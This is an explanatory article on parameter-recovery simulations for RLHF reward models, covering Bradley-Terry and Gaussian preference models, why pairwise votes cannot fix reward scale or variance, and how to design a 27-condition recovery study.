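# Parameter-recovery simulations for reward models, and how they compare with preference-only baselines

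## What is a parameter-recovery study, and what is a preference-only baseline?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of fitting a chatbot to people's preferences. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score any response, and the chatbot then trains to produce responses that score well. Most reward models give one number per response. Some newer ones give two, one for how good the response is on average and one for how much annotators differ about it. A parameter-recovery study tests whether a reward model estimates these numbers correctly. A researcher chooses the true numbers, simulates judgements from them, fits the model to those judgements, and checks whether the fitted numbers match the true ones.

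Parameter-recovery studies use simulated data because the true parameters behind real people's choices are unknown. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody observes the reward of a response directly, so researchers have to infer it from comparisons. They test reward models on votes the models did not train on, but a model can predict votes well while its parameter estimates are wrong. In a simulation, researchers choose the true values, so they can check the estimates against them. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a primer for psychologists, gives the example of a simulated learner with a learning rate of 0.2 and a choice-consistency parameter of 3. Fitting the model to the learner's choices should give estimates close to 0.2 and 3.

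### The recovery loop

The latent utility of a response is the value a judge puts on it when reading it. It is latent because only the judge's choice is recorded. This value varies between judges and may vary for the same judge from day to day, so each response has a distribution of latent utilities. The distribution's mean is the reward mean, r, and its variance is the reward variance, s², where s is the standard deviation.

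The loop itself is short. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe it as simulating, fitting and comparing. For a reward model with a mean and a variance it runs like this:

1. Choose an r and an s for every response. These are the ground truth.
2. Simulate judges. For each one, draw a latent utility for each of the two responses and record which is higher.
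3. Throw away everything except the recorded choices.
4. Fit the model to the choices.
5. Compare the fitted values with the ground truth.

For example, response A has r = 0.5 and s = 0.6, and response B has r = 0 and s = 0.8. Five simulated judges might produce the following draws.

| Judge | Utility of A (hidden) | Utility of B (hidden) | Vote (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | −0.40 | A |
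| 2 | −0.16 | 0.32 | B |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.80 | A |
| 4 | 0.38 | −1.04 | A |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.96 | B |

The fitting procedure receives only the last column, which has three votes for A and two for B. The true values imply that A wins 69% of the time, so a 60% share is about as close as five votes can get. In roughly 17% of runs with five judges, B would win the majority even though A has the higher mean. This is why a recovery study uses many votes on many pairs, and why a single run is weak evidence.

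Recovery has worked if the fitted values track the true ones closely and aren't systematically too high or too low. If it fails, Wilson and Collins suspect either a bug in the code (in their experience "fairly likely") or too little data. Reward models have a third possible cause of failure, because preferences leave some parameters undetermined however many votes there are. Even successful recovery only shows how the method performs in the best case, because the simulated judges follow the fitted model's assumptions exactly, which real people almost certainly don't.

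Recovery is usually a matter of degree, and it can succeed in some conditions and fail in others. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested recovery on a model that explains preferences by mixing several rankings. The procedure recovered the true parameters in most of the conditions tried, but failed when there were many rankings with highly correlated scores or when noise dominated the comparisons. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), the rank correlation between true and recovered values of one individual-difference measure was 0.90 on a pedestrian task and between 0.72 and 0.84 on a highway task, depending on the run.

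A psychologist's learning model may have two parameters per person, while a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has ever compared. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators typically compare each response only once, which gives half as many comparisons as responses. That is too few to estimate a separate r for each response, so a neural network computes r, and s if the model has one, from features of the prompt and the response. In a recovery study, researchers try to recover the network's output for each response rather than its weights, since quite different weights can produce the same output.

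### From rewards to votes

To simulate votes or to fit a model to them, a researcher needs a formula that turns rewards into the probability of a choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here P is the probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second, r₁ and r₂ are the responses' mean rewards, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. P is 50% when the mean rewards are equal, 73% when r₁ is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2.

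The Bradley–Terry model's logistic shape follows from assuming that each latent utility is the reward plus a random error, drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. The errors have a non-zero mean, but it cancels when one utility is subtracted from the other. Their standard deviation is about 1.28 for every response. Because the model fixes this variance in advance, it can't represent one response as more divisive than another.

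The Gaussian reward model lifts that restriction. Latent utility follows a normal distribution, and each response has its own mean and its own variance:

P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

P, r₁ and r₂ mean what they did before, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two latent utilities. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The first response wins when its utility is higher than the second's. The difference between the utilities is normal, with mean r₁ − r₂ and variance s₁² + s₂², so the probability of winning depends on the reward gap relative to the combined spread. In the example above, the gap is 0.5 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, which gives Φ(0.5), or 69%.

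If two responses differ by 1 in average quality and both have s = 0.5, the better one wins 92% of votes. If both have s = 2, it wins 64%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same votes lacks the extra parameters for spread, so it gives a reward gap of 2.46 in the first case and 0.57 in the second, even though the difference in average quality is the same.

The Gaussian formula also assumes a judge's two utilities are independent, which is doubtful when the responses are similar. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, therefore subtract a correlation term, 2ρs₁s₂, from the variance under the square root during training, and set ρ from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. Other Gaussian models keep the logistic function and average it over the two normal distributions, so a choice remains partly random even when both utilities are fixed. A recovery study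 has to specify which version generated its votes, because the same r and s give different probabilities under each.

### Hard and soft labels

When several people judge the same pair of responses, their votes can be combined into a hard or soft label for training. A hard label records only the majority's choice. A soft label is the share of judges who preferred the first response. The five simulated votes give a hard label of "A" and a soft label of 0.6.

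Soft and hard labels use the same training loss. For one pair with label C, the loss is −[C log P + (1 − C) log(1 − P)], where P is the model's predicted probability, and it is smallest when P equals C. With the soft label of 0.6, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to this one pair gives a reward gap of 0.41. The Gaussian model gives a gap of 0.25 combined standard deviations, against a true value of 0.5. Five judges could not have produced an estimate of 0.5, because the next possible share, 0.8, corresponds to 0.84. The hard label sets C to 1, as a unanimous vote would, and training then widens the gap without limit unless the other pairs in the data or a deliberate constraint on training prevent it.

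Majority voting is nonetheless common practice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) objects that it discards minority views, and treats disagreement as information worth learning from. The case for soft labels is even clearer for recovery, since reward variance shows up in preference data only through how votes split. But the Bradley–Terry model's spread stays fixed even with soft labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained the model on real data with majority-vote labels and with soft labels, and found smaller reward gaps with soft labels because the model had treated disagreement as closeness in quality.

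### Two things called variance

"Variance" and "uncertainty" have a second meaning in this literature. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, uses the standard statistical terms. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge due to limited feedback. The total variance of a vote is the sum of the two. The epistemic part is how much the predicted vote varies across parameter settings that are plausible given the data, and the aleatoric part is how random the vote would still be if the parameters were known.

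For the two responses from earlier, the standard error on A's share of the votes is about 21 percentage points with five votes and about 0.2 points with 50,000. This uncertainty comes from ignorance, so it shrinks with more data. The spreads of 0.6 and 0.8 don't shrink, because they describe the judges. A model's score for a response may also be very uncertain even when every human judge would agree on it, if the training data contain nothing like that response.

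A recovery study of a Gaussian reward model tries to recover the reward variance, s², which is the spread in people's judgements. *RewardUQ* deals instead with uncertainty from limited data, for instance by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained a mean-and-variance model on preferences alone. They state that its variance does not represent a shortage of data and need not vanish with infinite data. They attribute it to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input. This could be who the annotator was, what instructions they had, or plain inconsistency. A single s² combines the variance from all of these sources.

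Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, fit a Gaussian reward to preferences and compute a single uncertainty score from how much the reward distributions of different responses overlap. The score rose as they flipped more of the training labels, up to the point where half were flipped, and it also rose on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text unlike the training data. A single score may be convenient for steering a chatbot away from doubtful rewards, but a high score could mean either that people disagree or that the text is unfamiliar to the model, and a recovery study needs to distinguish these.

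### Why anyone wants the variance

Annotators often disagree, and most of their disagreement doesn't look like error. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair, and found that preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or ambiguous prompts.

A mean alone hides this. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, slightly annoys the majority and matters a great deal to the rest. Suppose 80% of users value such a response at −0.25 and 20% value it at +1. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5. A bland response that every user values at zero has the same mean and no spread. A developer would probably want to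 treat the two differently, perhaps by asking about the user's circumstances first, and only the variance tells them apart. (These figures also strain the Gaussian model. With equal means it predicts an even vote, yet four users in five would pick the bland response. Opinion split into two camps is not bell-shaped.)

The variance can also be used directly to rank answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. Ranking answers by the mean from their mean-and-variance model put the harmful answer above the safe one 30.5% of the time. Ranking by a pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of each answer's distribution, reduced this to 20.3%. The rate for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data was 25.1%, so modelling the variance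 helped only when the ranking used it. Switching from the mean to the pessimistic score also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.4% to 66.4%.

### Preference-only baselines

A preference-only baseline is a comparison model fitted only to records of which response judges preferred. The term refers to the model's data, so the model can use any formula. Researchers need these baselines to measure how much of a result preferences alone would have produced, because most methods for recovering the variance add another kind of data.

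The two most important baselines are the Bradley–Terry model and a Gaussian model fitted to preferences alone. The Bradley–Terry model is usually trained on soft labels and sometimes also on hard ones. It has no s, so a recovery study can score it only on reward means and predicted votes. The Gaussian model, which is essentially the mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, outputs an s for every response that researchers can compare with the true s.

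Fang and colleagues simulate two preference-only baselines, Bradley–Terry and Gaussian, alongside a model that also trains on anchor labels, which are judgements of whether a single response exceeds a fixed quality threshold. All the models use the same small neural network up to the final layer. The Gaussian baseline and the anchor model also use the same preference formula, so any difference in how well they recover s comes from the anchor labels and the extra term those labels add to the training loss. The Bradley–Terry baseline differs from the anchor model in both formula and data, so a gap between those two is harder to interpret.

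## What can pairwise preferences reveal about reward means and variances?

Preferences alone don't contain enough information to determine r and s, and a researcher needs to know this before asking how well a model recovers them. Even unlimited votes don't determine the zero point or the unit of the reward scale, and both can differ from prompt to prompt. If each prompt has only two responses, votes also don't determine which of the two is more divisive.

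A parameter is identifiable if the probability distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely. Two parameter settings are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything a researcher could observe, which for preference data means the same preference probability for every pair of responses. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) applies the same idea to whole theories of choice. Two theories are equivalent for a kind of experiment if no possible result could lead a researcher to reject one in favour of the other.

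More votes give a better estimate of how often A beats B, but if two settings of the reward means and variances imply the same win rate for A, no number of votes will distinguish them.

### Three worlds with the same votes

Suppose A beats B in 76% of a very large number of votes. At least three worlds would produce this result.

| World | r of A and B | s of A and B | Reward gap | Combined spread | Share for A |
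|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 76.0% |
| 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2.828 | 76.0% |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 1.2 and 0.75 | 1 | 1.415 | 76.0% |

The Gaussian formula uses only the ratio of the gap to the combined spread, and that ratio is 0.71 in all three. (World 3 matches the others to about 0.01 percentage points. For an exact match, B's spread would have to be 0.748.)

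World 2 is World 1 with rewards measured in a different unit. World 3 differs in substance, because judges there disagree more about A than about B. Votes on more responses might distinguish World 3 from World 1, but never World 2 from World 1, because doubling r and s for the new responses too would leave every vote share unchanged.

Equal vote shares can also come from unequal gaps between means. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who introduced the Gaussian model of comparison in the 1920s, gave an example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Three handwriting specimens have spreads in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2.25. The second is better than the first by 1 unit on average, and the third is better than the second by 1.5 units, yet judges prefer the better specimen 71% of the time in both pairs.

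### Shifts and multipliers

Fang and colleagues prove that two changes to r and s never affect a preference probability. The first adds a constant b to every mean. It cancels in the reward gap:

(r₁ + b) − (r₂ + b) = r₁ − r₂

The second multiplies every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c. It cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction:

(cr₁ − cr₂) / √(c²s₁² + c²s₂²) = (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

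Since the fraction stays the same, so does P. The two changes can also be combined, so for each setting of r and s, infinitely many others give the same P.

In the Bradley–Terry model only the shift remains, because its fixed noise also sets the unit, though only by assumption.

The free multiplier also causes practical problems. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) fits models of this family to 1.37 million comparisons between 129 chatbots, and warns that the estimates can collapse towards zero and make the optimisation unstable. To address this, it makes the scores average zero and fixes the total variance, measured around the average chatbot, at one. Such a constraint selects one member of each set of equivalent parameter settings but adds no information about the judges, so the spreads are meaningful only relative to one another.

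### A separate scale for every prompt

Fang and colleagues use one b and one c for the whole dataset. But judges compare responses to the same prompt, so the algebra works equally well if b and c differ from prompt to prompt. Write x for the prompt and y for the response, and let

r′(x, y) = c(x) r(x, y) + b(x)

s′(x, y) = c(x) s(x, y)

where b(x) can be any number and c(x) any positive number. For two responses to prompt x, b(x) cancels in the gap and c(x) cancels in the fraction, exactly as before. No vote ever sets a response to one prompt against a response to another, so nothing ties c(x) at one prompt to its value elsewhere.

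Preferences can't show that a question about gun control is more divisive than a request for a birthday poem. If the gun-control answers have five times the spread of the poems and five times the reward gaps, dividing every r and s for the gun-control question by five leaves all the votes unchanged. With enough responses to each prompt, preferences can still show that one gun-control answer is twice as divisive as another, because c(x) cancels in the ratio of two spreads. They can also show how large a reward gap is relative to those spreads.

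Under the Bradley–Terry model, pairwise preferences identify b(x) but not c(x). Liu and colleagues similarly note that when reward is a weighted sum of features, votes identify only the combinations of weights that affect reward differences. A feature that depends only on the prompt is the same for both responses, so votes don't constrain its weight.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward model is used. A pessimistic score such as r − 2s becomes c(x)(r − 2s) + b(x), which leaves the order of answers to each prompt unchanged. The ambiguity therefore does not affect ranking answers to a jailbreak by a low percentile, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. It does matter when training a chatbot, where the usual objective, as Liu and colleagues set it out, is the average reward across prompts minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. A shift b(x) does not change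 the best policy, but a large c(x) gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty on that prompt, so two reward models that predict identical votes can produce different chatbots.

The same problem arises when a recovery study scores its estimates. In the simulation by Fang and colleagues, one component of the true s depends only on the prompt, and a preference-only Gaussian model could get that component wrong even if it predicted every vote perfectly.

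### Counting the unknowns

For one prompt with n responses and independent latent utilities, there are n means and n standard deviations, or 2n unknowns. Setting one response's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 fixes the arbitrary zero point and unit, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Votes provide one probability for each pair of responses, or n(n − 1)/2 in total.

| Responses to the prompt | Free parameters | Preference probabilities |
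|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

At least four responses are needed. With fewer, there are more unknowns than equations, and a continuous range of settings gives the same votes.

The count goes back to Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which sets out five cases of the model with increasingly strong assumptions.

| Case | Judges | Correlation between the two utilities | Spreads |
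|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, judging many times | The same for every pair | Free |
| II | A group, each judging a pair once | The same for every pair | Free |
| III | Either | Zero | Free |
| IV | Either | Zero | Nearly equal |
| V | Either | Zero | Equal |

Thurstone's Case III is the Gaussian reward model. Thurstone noted that Case I would be insoluble if each pair had its own correlation, because every new equation would add a new unknown. A single shared correlation adds only one unknown and raises the minimum number of specimens from four to five.

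Having enough equations is necessary but doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because some may be redundant. For example, if all the responses have equal means, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the spreads are, so the votes give no information about s. The problem can remain when only some means are equal. If three of four responses share a mean, any two of the three votes among them establish that equality. The third adds no information, which leaves five useful equations for six unknowns.

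Thurstone's own shortcut contains a less obvious failure. Case IV replaces the square root with a linear approximation:

r₁ − r₂ = 0.707 z (s₁ + s₂)

where z is the number for which Φ(z) equals the first specimen's share of the votes. Four specimens give six linear equations in six unknowns, and Thurstone concluded that four were enough. But suppose the spreads are all really 1 and the true means are m₁, m₂ and so on, with the first specimen's mean at 0. Then setting each specimen's r to m + km²/2 and its s to 1 + km satisfies every equation, for any k that keeps the spreads positive. The first specimen still has mean 0 and spread 1, so fixing the zero point and unit doesn't help, and neither does adding more specimens.

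The exact formula gives different probabilities for these alternatives, but the differences are tiny. Four responses with means 0, 1, 2 and 3 and spreads of 1 give almost the same votes as four with means 0, 1.17, 2.61 and 4.26 and spreads 1, 1.32, 1.55 and 1.74. In the second setting, judges disagree much more about the best response than about the worst. All six pairwise probabilities agree to within 0.05 percentage points, so telling the two settings apart would take millions of votes per pair.

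Something similar may happen in models trained on real votes. Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation between estimated means and estimated spreads in their preference-only Gaussian model, and a weaker one when they added anchor labels. Drift along this nearly flat direction could produce such a correlation, but so could correct estimates if people's disagreement really does rise or fall with quality.

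Later work on Thurstone's cases improved the solution methods but also found more ambiguity. Burros and Gibson (1954), in *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment*, dropped the requirement that spreads be nearly equal. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, worked out which other patterns of variance and covariance are equivalent to Case III and Case V. If utilities may correlate freely, votes depend on the variance of the difference between two utilities, so changing the covariances can offset a change in the individual variances. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, even set every variance to 1 without worsening the model's fit. Any claim that preferences reveal which response is more divisive therefore depends on an assumption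 about correlation, which the Gaussian reward model assumes is zero.

### Two responses per prompt

Preference datasets often have only two responses to each prompt, which gives one probability for two free parameters. If A beats B 76% of the time and B has mean 0 and spread 1, A could have mean 1 and spread 1, mean 2.24 and spread 3, or infinitely many other combinations.

A neural network trained on such data still gives a definite r and s for each response because it shares weights across prompts, so votes on one prompt influence its estimates for another. The accuracy of those estimates depends on how the true r and s vary from prompt to prompt.

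Suppose the better response wins 76% of votes on one prompt and 64% on another. A researcher who assumes that the reward gap is 1 on both prompts will conclude that the spreads are twice as large on the second, while one who assumes that every spread is 1 will conclude that the second gap is half as large. Both conclusions fit the votes, and more votes on the same two pairs wouldn't distinguish them.

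Some assumptions would be strong enough to fix the scale. If r and s depended only on a response's style, and there were four styles, then different prompts could supply the six pairings and the votes could be pooled. If a stock refusal had the same mean and spread on every prompt, it would fix b(x) and c(x) everywhere. But these assumptions are claims about people and could be false. A weaker assumption, that r and s change smoothly between similar prompts, isn't enough, because if b(x) and c(x) are also smooth, the transformed means and spreads are as smooth as the originals.

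Identifiability also depends on what "unlimited data" would contain. If a chatbot writes fresh responses whenever someone submits a prompt, an unlimited dataset would include many responses to that prompt, paired in many ways. Relative spreads within the prompt might then be identifiable in principle. When a real dataset has only one pair per prompt, the network has to infer the missing pairings from other prompts.

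The range of the features can also matter. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) studies a model in which the outcome depends on the items' scores, measured features of the comparison, and noise with an unspecified distribution. Its toy example has a single feature, which takes values between −5 and −2 or between 2 and 5. The model then can't be identified if the items' scores differ by less than 1. This could happen if, for instance, the noise never exceeded 1 in either direction. The feature would then decide every comparison by itself, and the outcomes would be the same for any scores that differ by less than 1.

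### What the shape of the noise contributes

The argument so far assumes normal distributions, and votes provide only a weak check on that assumption. For example, if three equally spaced responses have equal spreads and each beats the next one down 73.1% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the best beats the worst in 88.1% of votes, while the normal model predicts 89.1%.

Even a perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry formula wouldn't identify the underlying noise distribution. Yellott showed that Gumbel noise is one of several kinds that produce exactly that formula for pairs, and that identifying it requires choices among three options. Normal noise with equal spreads is an exception, since no other noise distribution in Yellott's class of models can fully duplicate its pairwise predictions. But that class assumes the same noise distribution for every option, so the result doesn't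 apply to models with a separate spread for each response.

A model that estimates a separate spread for each response can fit pairwise preferences closely even if it assumes the wrong noise shape. Suppose four responses follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the same noise for each. A Gaussian model with means 0, 0.95, 1.82 and 2.77 and spreads 1.18, 1, 1 and 1.18 matches the vote shares for all six pairs to within about 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who trusted that fit would report that judges disagree more about the best and worst responses than about the middle two, although the true spreads are all equal.

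For a single observer, Thurstone defended normality as part of the definition of the scale, which he stretched or squeezed until the distribution for one specimen became normal. This is always possible for one specimen, but the same stretching may not make the distributions for the others normal, and Thurstone proposed testing whether it does. For a group of judges, he called normality an assumption and considered it safe as long as the group isn't "split in some curious way with prejudices". The Pell Grant example is a split of this kind, because most users are mildly annoyed by a response and a minority value it highly.

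### Can preferences at least rank the means?

Under the Gaussian model, pairwise preferences can reveal which of two responses has the higher mean reward, because A wins more than half the votes exactly when its mean is higher. Without normality, even this conclusion can fail. Replacing every latent utility U with e^(cU), where c is positive, preserves which of two utilities is larger, so every vote stays the same. But it stretches high values more than low ones, which raises the mean of a widely spread response more than that of a narrowly spread one. If the response with the lower mean has the wider spread, a large enough c gives it the higher mean.

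Economists have argued over this problem in research on happiness, where surveys ask people to choose among ordered answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed that standard methods can't identify which of two groups is happier on average unless the groups' variances are exactly equal. They reversed prominent results in nine areas of happiness research by changing the assumed distribution. Bond and Lang (2018), in an empirical appendix of the same title, give the formula for the reversal. In the notation used for rewards, if A has the higher mean and B the larger variance, the order of the means flips once

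c > 2(r_A − r_B) / (s_B² − s_A²)

Some reversals need an extreme scale. If A has mean 0.5 and spread 0.6, and B has mean 0 and spread 0.8, the order flips when c exceeds 3.57. At that point, A's average utility is at the 86th percentile of its own distribution and B's is at the 92nd. Bond and Lang offer US wealth as a reference point for skewness, where the mean is at the 80th percentile, and few people would expect judgements of chatbot answers to be more skewed than that. But a modest skew is enough to reverse a close ranking. If the means were only 0.1 apart, c would need to exceed only 0.71, which puts the averages at the 58th and 61st percentiles.

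The happiness results also depend on the assumed scale. Assuming normally distributed happiness, Bond and Lang found that average happiness in US data fell slightly as national income rose. Skewing the scale to the left with c of about 0.68 was enough to remove this negative relationship, but a positive relationship became statistically significant at the 5% level only when c reached 2.25.

*A Happy Probability* (2024), a reply to Bond and Lang, objects that their test is too strict. Equal steps on a happiness scale may not stand for exactly equal differences in feeling, but they may be close enough that treating the scale as cardinal makes no practical difference. This is a reasonable answer for surveys in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10, since researchers can study how evenly people use the numbers. It helps less with pairwise votes, which contain no numbers, so evidence that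 the reward scale is close to cardinal would have to come from another kind of data.

An increasing transformation of the utility scale preserves the order of the medians but can change the order of the means. In a Gaussian model, r is both the mean and the median, so if some common scale makes all the utilities normal, the model's ranking by r is also a correct ranking by median on any increasing transformation of that scale. A developer who wants the response with the highest average utility also needs to know the scale.

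## How is a recovery experiment designed?

A widely used scheme for planning simulation studies comes from medical statistics. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) divides a design into five parts, abbreviated ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms (also called data-generating processes), estimands, methods and performance measures. An estimand is the quantity a study tries to estimate, the methods are the models under comparison, and the performance measures summarise how close the estimates come to the truth. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) turns the scheme into a template that researchers can fill in and register before running their simulations.

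Writing down each part of the design helps researchers notice omissions. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of a statistics journal. Of the 64 whose main target was an estimand, 13 didn't specify it.

A useful aim for a reward-model experiment would be to find out how many responses per prompt and how many votes per pair a Gaussian model needs to recover reward variances from preferences alone, and whether it estimates reward means any worse than a Bradley–Terry model does. Asking only whether a Gaussian model can recover the variances is too vague, because the answer depends on the data. To meet this aim, the study would fit both models to the same soft labels. A study could test the Gaussian model alone, but Siepe and colleagues warn that results for a single method are ambiguous when there is no clear standard for good performance.

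### Fixing the zero and the unit

The researcher must fix the reward's zero and unit before it can serve as an estimand. Suppose response A's mean reward is 1 higher than B's and both have standard deviation s = 1, so that A wins 76% of votes. Given unlimited votes, the estimated reward gap is 1.15 under a Bradley–Terry model, 1 under a Gaussian model with both standard deviations fixed at 1, and 0.71 under a simplified normal model, P = Φ(r₁ − r₂). All three models reproduce the 76% win rate exactly. Two of them look biased when scored against the true gap of 1, but only because they use different units.

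Morris and colleagues describe the same problem in clinical trials. The size of a treatment's effect on the odds of recovery depends on whether the model adjusts for patients' characteristics, so two correct models can disagree and one of them will seem biased. They suggest converting one estimate into the other's terms, or targeting a quantity that both models estimate. Reward models all predict vote shares, so a study can always compare them on those predictions.

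To compare the means r and spreads s directly, the researcher has to fix a zero and a unit for each prompt, because votes don't determine either. One way is to subtract the prompt's average r from each r, then divide every r and s by the square root of the prompt's average s². Once the researcher has done this to both the true and estimated values, the sensible estimands are the reward gaps, in units of typical disagreement, and the ratios between spreads.

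*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) handles the unit differently. It simulates a user whose taste in images is a known vector, and scores the estimated vector by its cosine distance from the true one. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors, so the unit doesn't affect the score, but the score also can't show whether the model got the strength of the user's preferences right.

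### Choosing true values that votes can reveal

Before running anything, a researcher can check whether the differences of interest would show up in the votes. With a mean gap of 1, changing s from (1, 1) to (1, 2) lowers the better response's share from 76.0% to 67.3%, a difference of 0.0876. The standard error of a share based on n votes is √(P(1 − P)/n). Setting the difference equal to two standard errors gives

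n = 4P(1 − P) / 0.0876² = (4 × 0.673 × 0.327) / 0.0876² ≈ 115

So it takes roughly 100 votes on that pair. Even then, a test at two standard errors would detect the change only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 200 votes. The number needed depends heavily on the gap:

| Reward gap | Share when s = (1, 1) | Share when s = (1, 2) | Votes for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
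| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | No number is enough |
| 0.25 | 57.0% | 54.5% | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 58.8% | 390 |
| 1 | 76.0% | 67.3% | 115 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 81.4% | 53 |

Comparisons with huge gaps also reveal little. With a gap of 8, the better response wins at least 99.98% of votes in both cases. Schacht and colleagues face this problem when choosing which comparisons to show real users, because how much a comparison reveals depends on the parameters they want to learn. In a simulation, the experimenter knows those parameters and can calculate in advance how much each comparison will reveal.

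The table's figures are optimistic, though, because they assume the researcher already knows the gap. A share of 67.3% could equally come from two spreads of 1 and a gap of 0.63. Detecting unequal spreads without knowing the gaps takes at least three responses. For example, if three responses have means of 0, 1 and 2 and spreads of 1, 2 and 1, each response beats the one below it in 67% of votes. With equal spreads, those two results would mean that the best response beats the worst in 81% of votes, but the true figure is 92%. Detecting that mismatch at two standard errors takes about 100 votes on each of the three pairs.

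Spreads that rise steadily with the means are hard to distinguish from equal spreads, so it is safer to assign spreads independently of the means, unless the experiment is meant to test this difficulty.

### Twenty-seven conditions

Here is one full design. Suppose half of the responses contain a joke, and that jokes don't change a response's average quality but may make judges disagree more about it. Each response has ten quality features, which are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and a marker for whether it contains a joke. Its r is a weighted sum of the ten features, with the weights scaled so that r has a variance of 1 across responses. Two responses to the same prompt then differ by about 1.1 on average. Its s depends only on whether it contains a joke, and has three levels of difference:

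| Difference in s | s without joke | s with joke | Neither has a joke | One has a joke | Both have jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Mild | 0.82 | 1.15 | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| Strong | 0.63 | 1.26 | 87% | 76% | 71% |

The last three columns show how often the better response wins when the gap is 1. The average s² is 1 at every level. If the researcher had kept plain responses at s = 1 and raised jokes to s = 2, votes would be noisier overall in the strong condition. Any drop in accuracy could then come from either the added noise or the difference in spreads.

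Each dataset has 500 prompts, and a fresh simulated judge casts each vote on each pair. Crossing the three levels with 2, 4 or 8 responses per prompt and 1, 5 or 20 votes per pair gives 27 conditions:

| Responses per prompt | Votes per pair | Votes per dataset | No difference in s | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2,500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 10,000 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
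| 4 | 1 | 3,000 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 15,000 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 60,000 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 8 | 1 | 14,000 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| 8 | 5 | 70,000 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| 8 | 20 | 280,000 | 25 | 26 | 27 |

When a prompt has two responses, exactly one contains a joke. The combined spread is then √2 at every level, so conditions 1, 2 and 3 produce votes with identical probabilities, and no preference-only model can distinguish them. This is deliberate, because White, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *How to check a simulation study*, recommend including settings where the researcher already knows the answer. If the Gaussian model's estimated spreads differ between conditions 7, 8 and 9 by more than random error, the code has a bug.

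With four or eight responses, some pairs have no joke and others have two. The same weights produce r everywhere, so a model can compare how lopsided the votes are between pairs with no joke and pairs with two. It can also pool votes from many prompts, so it doesn't need 100 votes on any one pair. Condition 12 has one vote per pair, but 500 of its votes are between two plain responses and 500 are between two jokes. A rough calculation that treats the quality weights as known puts the estimated ratio of spreads between five and six standard errors from equality. In condition 11, where the difference is mild, the ratio is nearly three standard errors from equality.

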